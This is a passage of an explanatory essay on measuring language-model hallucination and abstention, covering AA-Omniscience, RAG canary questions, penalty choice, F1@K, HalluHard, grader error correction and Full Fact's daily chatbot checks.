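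That denominator shrinks as a model learns, which can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the selective model learns the answers to 30 of the 48 questions on which it abstained. It now gets 70 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 18. The number of errors hasn't changed, but the hallucination rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, because the 12 errors are now divided by 30 questions instead of 60.

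Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes rankings by the company Vectara, which are based on whether a model's output is faithful to a text it was given. A summary would fail such a test for adding a true fact from elsewhere, but not for repeating a mistake in the text.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test that subtracts points for wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous and easy ones. Models can't search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

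Another model sorts the answers into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. If the correct heating value of a fuel is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly right. The test reports three figures:

accuracy = right / all questions

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, leaving partly right answers aside.

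Only three of the 36 models in the first results scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
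| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index because it made fewer errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower hallucination rate than all three but gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't in the index's top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

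The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the top model and the most accurate one would compare at other penalties:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Score with no penalty | about 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | about 40 | about −20 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. With a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence target of 80%, it would score lower than a program that never answered.

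Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Models trained on the published questions should score higher on them. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign overall of such training. The test is also one of nine evaluations that count towards the company's main ranking, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues had called for this kind of change.

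### The small model with the lowest hallucination rate

In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for Grok 4.20. By August, the lowest was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This model has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so it probably can't answer many questions about tax law or medicine correctly.

Its hallucination rate was only about 1% because it rarely gave a clear answer. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an index of −1 and attributed this to abstention. A hallucination rate of about 1% means that it got at most about 1.5% of the questions wrong, and an index of −1 means that it got slightly fewer right than wrong, or at most about 1%. It therefore gave no clear answer to more than 97% of the questions, which makes it a real example of the near-silent model.

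The rate can be misleading for a model that answers more often, such as the slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had a hallucination rate of 22%. It was therefore wrong on about 20% of all questions, or about 70% of those it attempted. In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, but only about 26% of its answers were wrong. Someone who chose between the two models by hallucination rate would pick MiniCPM5-2B, even though most of its answers were wrong.

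The small models' caution is still useful, because a developer could use one to handle simple requests and pass the rest to a larger model or a search engine. But MiniCPM5-2B's index was −12, so even its few attempts lost more points than they gained under this scoring. A ranking by hallucination rate should at least show each model's coverage too.

### Questions that the documents can't answer

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model can still reply from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tests how often three commercial systems do this.

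One evaluation used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with one web document collected for each, and loaded the same collection into every system. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to include the answer. These gaps were unplanned, but the evaluation kept the questions as "canaries", which a system relying on its documents should decline to answer. Each system answered all 1,000 questions three times. It lost 4 points for each wrong answer and for each answer to a canary, even a correct one.

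The last three rows of the table remove that special rule and count true answers to canaries as right.

| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Abstained | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Canaries answered | 22% | 98% | 17% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
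| Score with a penalty of 9 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Penalty of 1, without the canary rule | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Penalty of 4, without the canary rule | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Penalty of 9, without the canary rule | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The systems were almost equally reliable when they answered and differed mainly in when they declined to answer. Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's system led at every penalty under the study's scoring. CustomGPT.ai overtook Gemini at a penalty of 9.

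The canary rule affects that last comparison more than the penalty does. Without the rule, Gemini beats OpenAI's system at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai until the penalty reaches about 13. A law firm that wants answers only from its own contracts has good reason to treat an answer from memory as a failure, since nobody can check it against the documents, but someone who just wants to know a footballer's date of birth has no such reason.

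Gemini answered 53 of the 54 canary trials and got 33 right, or 62%, compared with 97% of its answers overall. This is a bad sign even for someone who doesn't care where an answer comes from, because with a penalty of 4, answers with that accuracy lose an average of about 0.9 points each. Memory would probably help less with a company's private files, although Do Rosario and colleagues didn't test any.

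All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their logs, and their own product didn't lead on the main score. Only the OpenAI and Gemini systems were explicitly asked to decline when the documents had no answer. The study's 18 canaries are enough to distinguish Gemini from the other two systems, but not OpenAI's system from CustomGPT.ai, since those two differ by about one question.

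### Penalties in the question and penalties afterwards

Do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the systems about the penalty, so their scoring measures a product's operating point as users receive it. A tester can also rescore the same answers with any number of penalties. Kalai and colleagues' open rubric states the penalty in each question, so it measures whether a model can adjust its operating point to match.

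Suppose two models both get 60 questions right and 36 wrong and abstain on 4 when nobody mentions a penalty. With a penalty of 4 applied afterwards, each scores −84. The tester then repeats the test and states the penalty:

| With a stated penalty of 4 | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with useful confidence estimates | 50 | 5 | 45 | 30 |
| Model that abstains at random | 30 | 18 | 52 | −42 |

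One model can identify its doubtful answers but was answering too readily, and its developer may be able to fix that with a line in its instructions. The other now answers fewer questions but is no more reliable. A penalty applied afterwards can't distinguish these two cases, so it would be unfair to conclude from the −84 that both models are unable to identify their doubtful answers.

However, results under an open rubric may not predict behaviour in ordinary use well, since a model might be cautious only when a question mentions a penalty. In experiments by Kalai and colleagues and by Zong and colleagues, models also responded poorly to the exact numbers, so a low score can reflect trouble with the instruction as well as poor confidence estimates.

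AA-Omniscience lies between these methods. The model is told to abstain when it is unsure, but "confident" could mean 51% or 95%. A model that answers only at 95% confidence abstains on questions where it would have gained points on average, and one that answers at 51% arguably hasn't followed the instruction. Stating the 50% threshold in the instruction would remove this ambiguity.

A thorough evaluation would use both methods. The tester would ask the questions without mentioning scoring and publish the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions, then ask them again with stated confidence targets of, say, 50%, 75% and 90%. As the target rises, a model with useful confidence estimates should answer fewer questions and get a smaller share of those answers wrong. Its score should never fall below zero, because it could always have abstained and scored zero.

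### Who should choose the penalty

At present, the people who write a test usually choose the penalty for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience sets it at 1 for every subject, so an answer about a drug dose and one about a historical date are both worth giving at 51% confidence. Jackson and colleagues describe an index of zero, which means as many right answers as wrong ones, as neutral reliability, but a hospital would be unlikely to consider that neutral.

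Errors often harm people who neither wrote the test nor bought the system. A council's chatbot saves staff time, but a resident who gets a false answer about benefits may lose money. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a warning from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement over their own. This supports setting a high penalty for errors when users can't easily check an answer, and asking users or their representatives what the penalty should be.

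There is also a case for one standard penalty, because companies that could choose their own would probably each advertise the one at which their product came first. Publishing the counts solves most of this problem, since readers can then work out the range of penalties over which each model leads. For the three imaginary models, the lead changes at penalties of 0.83 and 3.33. The selective model leads between those values, so a buyer who thinks a wrong answer is about twice as bad as a right one is good can choose it without a more exact estimate.

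Test authors should still fix a main penalty before they see the results, and rank a program that always abstains alongside the models. Without that comparison, a reader might not notice that a model with an index of −10 did worse than it would have by never answering.

### Precision and recall of the claims in a long answer

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so evaluators split the answer into separate claims and check each one rather than marking the whole answer right or wrong. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, but it can't be measured exactly because nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts about a person or a disease.

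Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a substitute called F1@K. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of supported claims a reader would want, and recall is the number of supported claims in the response divided by *K*, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall.

Take a short answer with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported. With *K* = 30:

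| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9/10 = 90% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Recall at 30 | 9/30 = 30% | 30/30 = 100% |
| F1@30 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 10 |

The long answer scores almost twice as high, although it contains ten times as many unsupported claims. With *K* = 10, the short answer would score higher, at 0.90 to 0.86. The scores are equal at *K* = 11, so the choice of *K* determines which answer scores higher, much as the penalty does for short questions.

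F1@K can also encourage padding. Until an answer reaches *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2 × supported claims / (all claims + K)

As with ordinary F1, adding a claim raises the score, on average, if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer, that threshold is 22.5%. If its writer added 20 guesses and 6 were right, the answer would have 15 supported claims out of 30, and its score would rise from 0.45 to 0.50. Once an answer has 30 supported claims, more supported claims can't raise recall, and an unsupported claim lowers the score.

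F1@K gives no credit for abstaining. "I don't know" scores zero because it contains no supported claims, and an answer with 40 invented claims gets the same score. The measure also weights all claims equally. An answer about a medicine could reach *K* supported claims by giving its chemical formula, inventor and sales figures, but omit that pregnant women shouldn't take it.

### HalluHard

Precision alone can be easy to keep high. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% without web access. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, many about details that rarely appear online. The GPT-5 models' average rates on it were 65% to 85%, so neither test gives a rate that applies to these models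 in general.

Each HalluHard conversation has three turns, and another language model writes the follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

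| | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Research questions: faulty reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Research questions: source doesn't support the claim | 73.8% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Web search nearly eliminated faulty references but did less to make models report the sources' contents accurately. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. On programming, Opus 4.5's error rate rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

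A true claim with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% overstates the share of claims that were false. Counting it this way makes sense for a lawyer who has to cite the case. The average also combines rates with different denominators. For programming, Fan and colleagues count whole responses and flag any that contain at least one invented package or function. Longer responses are therefore more likely to fail, as with CriticGPT's critiques.

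Fan and colleagues recognise that a model can raise its precision by making fewer claims. To limit this, they check up to five random claims from each response. This makes the estimates more comparable, but they are still estimates of precision. On average, 10% of the claims sampled from the 10-claim answer above would be wrong, compared with 25% of those from the 40-claim answer. The result would not show that the longer answer contains 21 more supported claims.

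This affects comparisons between reasoning settings. On legal questions, Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high effort, but the number of different references cited in the checked claims rose from 734 to 1,073. The answers may have become considerably more informative even though the rate barely changed.

Measured abstention rates also depend on which unanswerable questions are used. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more readily on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model's training data usually contains a few traces of an obscure painting, which are enough to prompt a guess. A tester who uses only made-up names will therefore probably overestimate how often a model abstains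 when it should.

### When the grader is wrong

Language models do most of this checking, and a grader has an operating point of its own. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones. A model with 5% unsupported claims will appear to have 14%, and a much better one with 2% will appear to have 11.6%. Most of the measured errors belong to the grader. If testers know its two error rates from a sample that people have checked, they can correct the result:

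true rate = (measured rate − share of supported claims rejected) / (1 − both error rates)

A measured rate of 14% gives a corrected rate of (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%. The correction fails if the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

Fan and colleagues compared the verdicts of three automated judges with the agreed labels of two postgraduates who read the cited papers. One judge, Wei and colleagues' SAFE, relies on the short extracts shown in search engine results, whereas Fan and colleagues' own judge can open the full source.

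| Comparison | Agreement that the reference is correct | Agreement that the source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

SAFE can reject a true claim when an extract leaves out the table or footnote that supports it. HalluHard's judge had a six-point lead over SAFE, but the sample contained only about 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions. The lead represents about seven claims, too few to establish how much better the judge is. Agreement figures also combine wrongful rejections with wrongful acceptances, while the correction formula needs them separately.

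Graders may also favour models related to them. Do Rosario and colleagues graded answers by majority vote of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The panel wasn't fully independent, since two of these models also powered the OpenAI and Gemini systems. The panel was unanimous on 98.9% of answers. When a usage limit left one judge missing, a designated judge broke ties. Adding the missing votes later reversed all 12 grades decided this way, 10 of them in favour of CustomGPT.ai. That is a small share of 11,080 grades, but such errors can matter when systems are only a point or two apart.

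### Asking the same question every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People graded the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, use of current information, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

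TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, names the five chatbots tested as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. Their mistakes often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

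One of Gemini's errors would be hard to spot without the original figures. When asked how many migrants arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

A test that asks each question once can't show whether the answer would change if the question were asked again. It may still estimate the overall error rate well, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Do Rosario and colleagues' three runs, about 1% to 3% of individual results changed, but the ranking stayed the same. But someone who asks a chatbot about benefits asks only once, so the answer they get can depend on when they ask.

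Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to estimate a general error rate or rank the chatbots, however often the team repeats them. The report is more useful for finding faults that the three counts leave out. Several chatbots, for example, gave one rule for the whole UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, so their answers were correct for only some readers. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the main problem is that chatbots use the same confident tone whether an answer is correct or out of date. Scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention ignores tone, so warning that a benefit rate may have changed doesn't raise a model's score.
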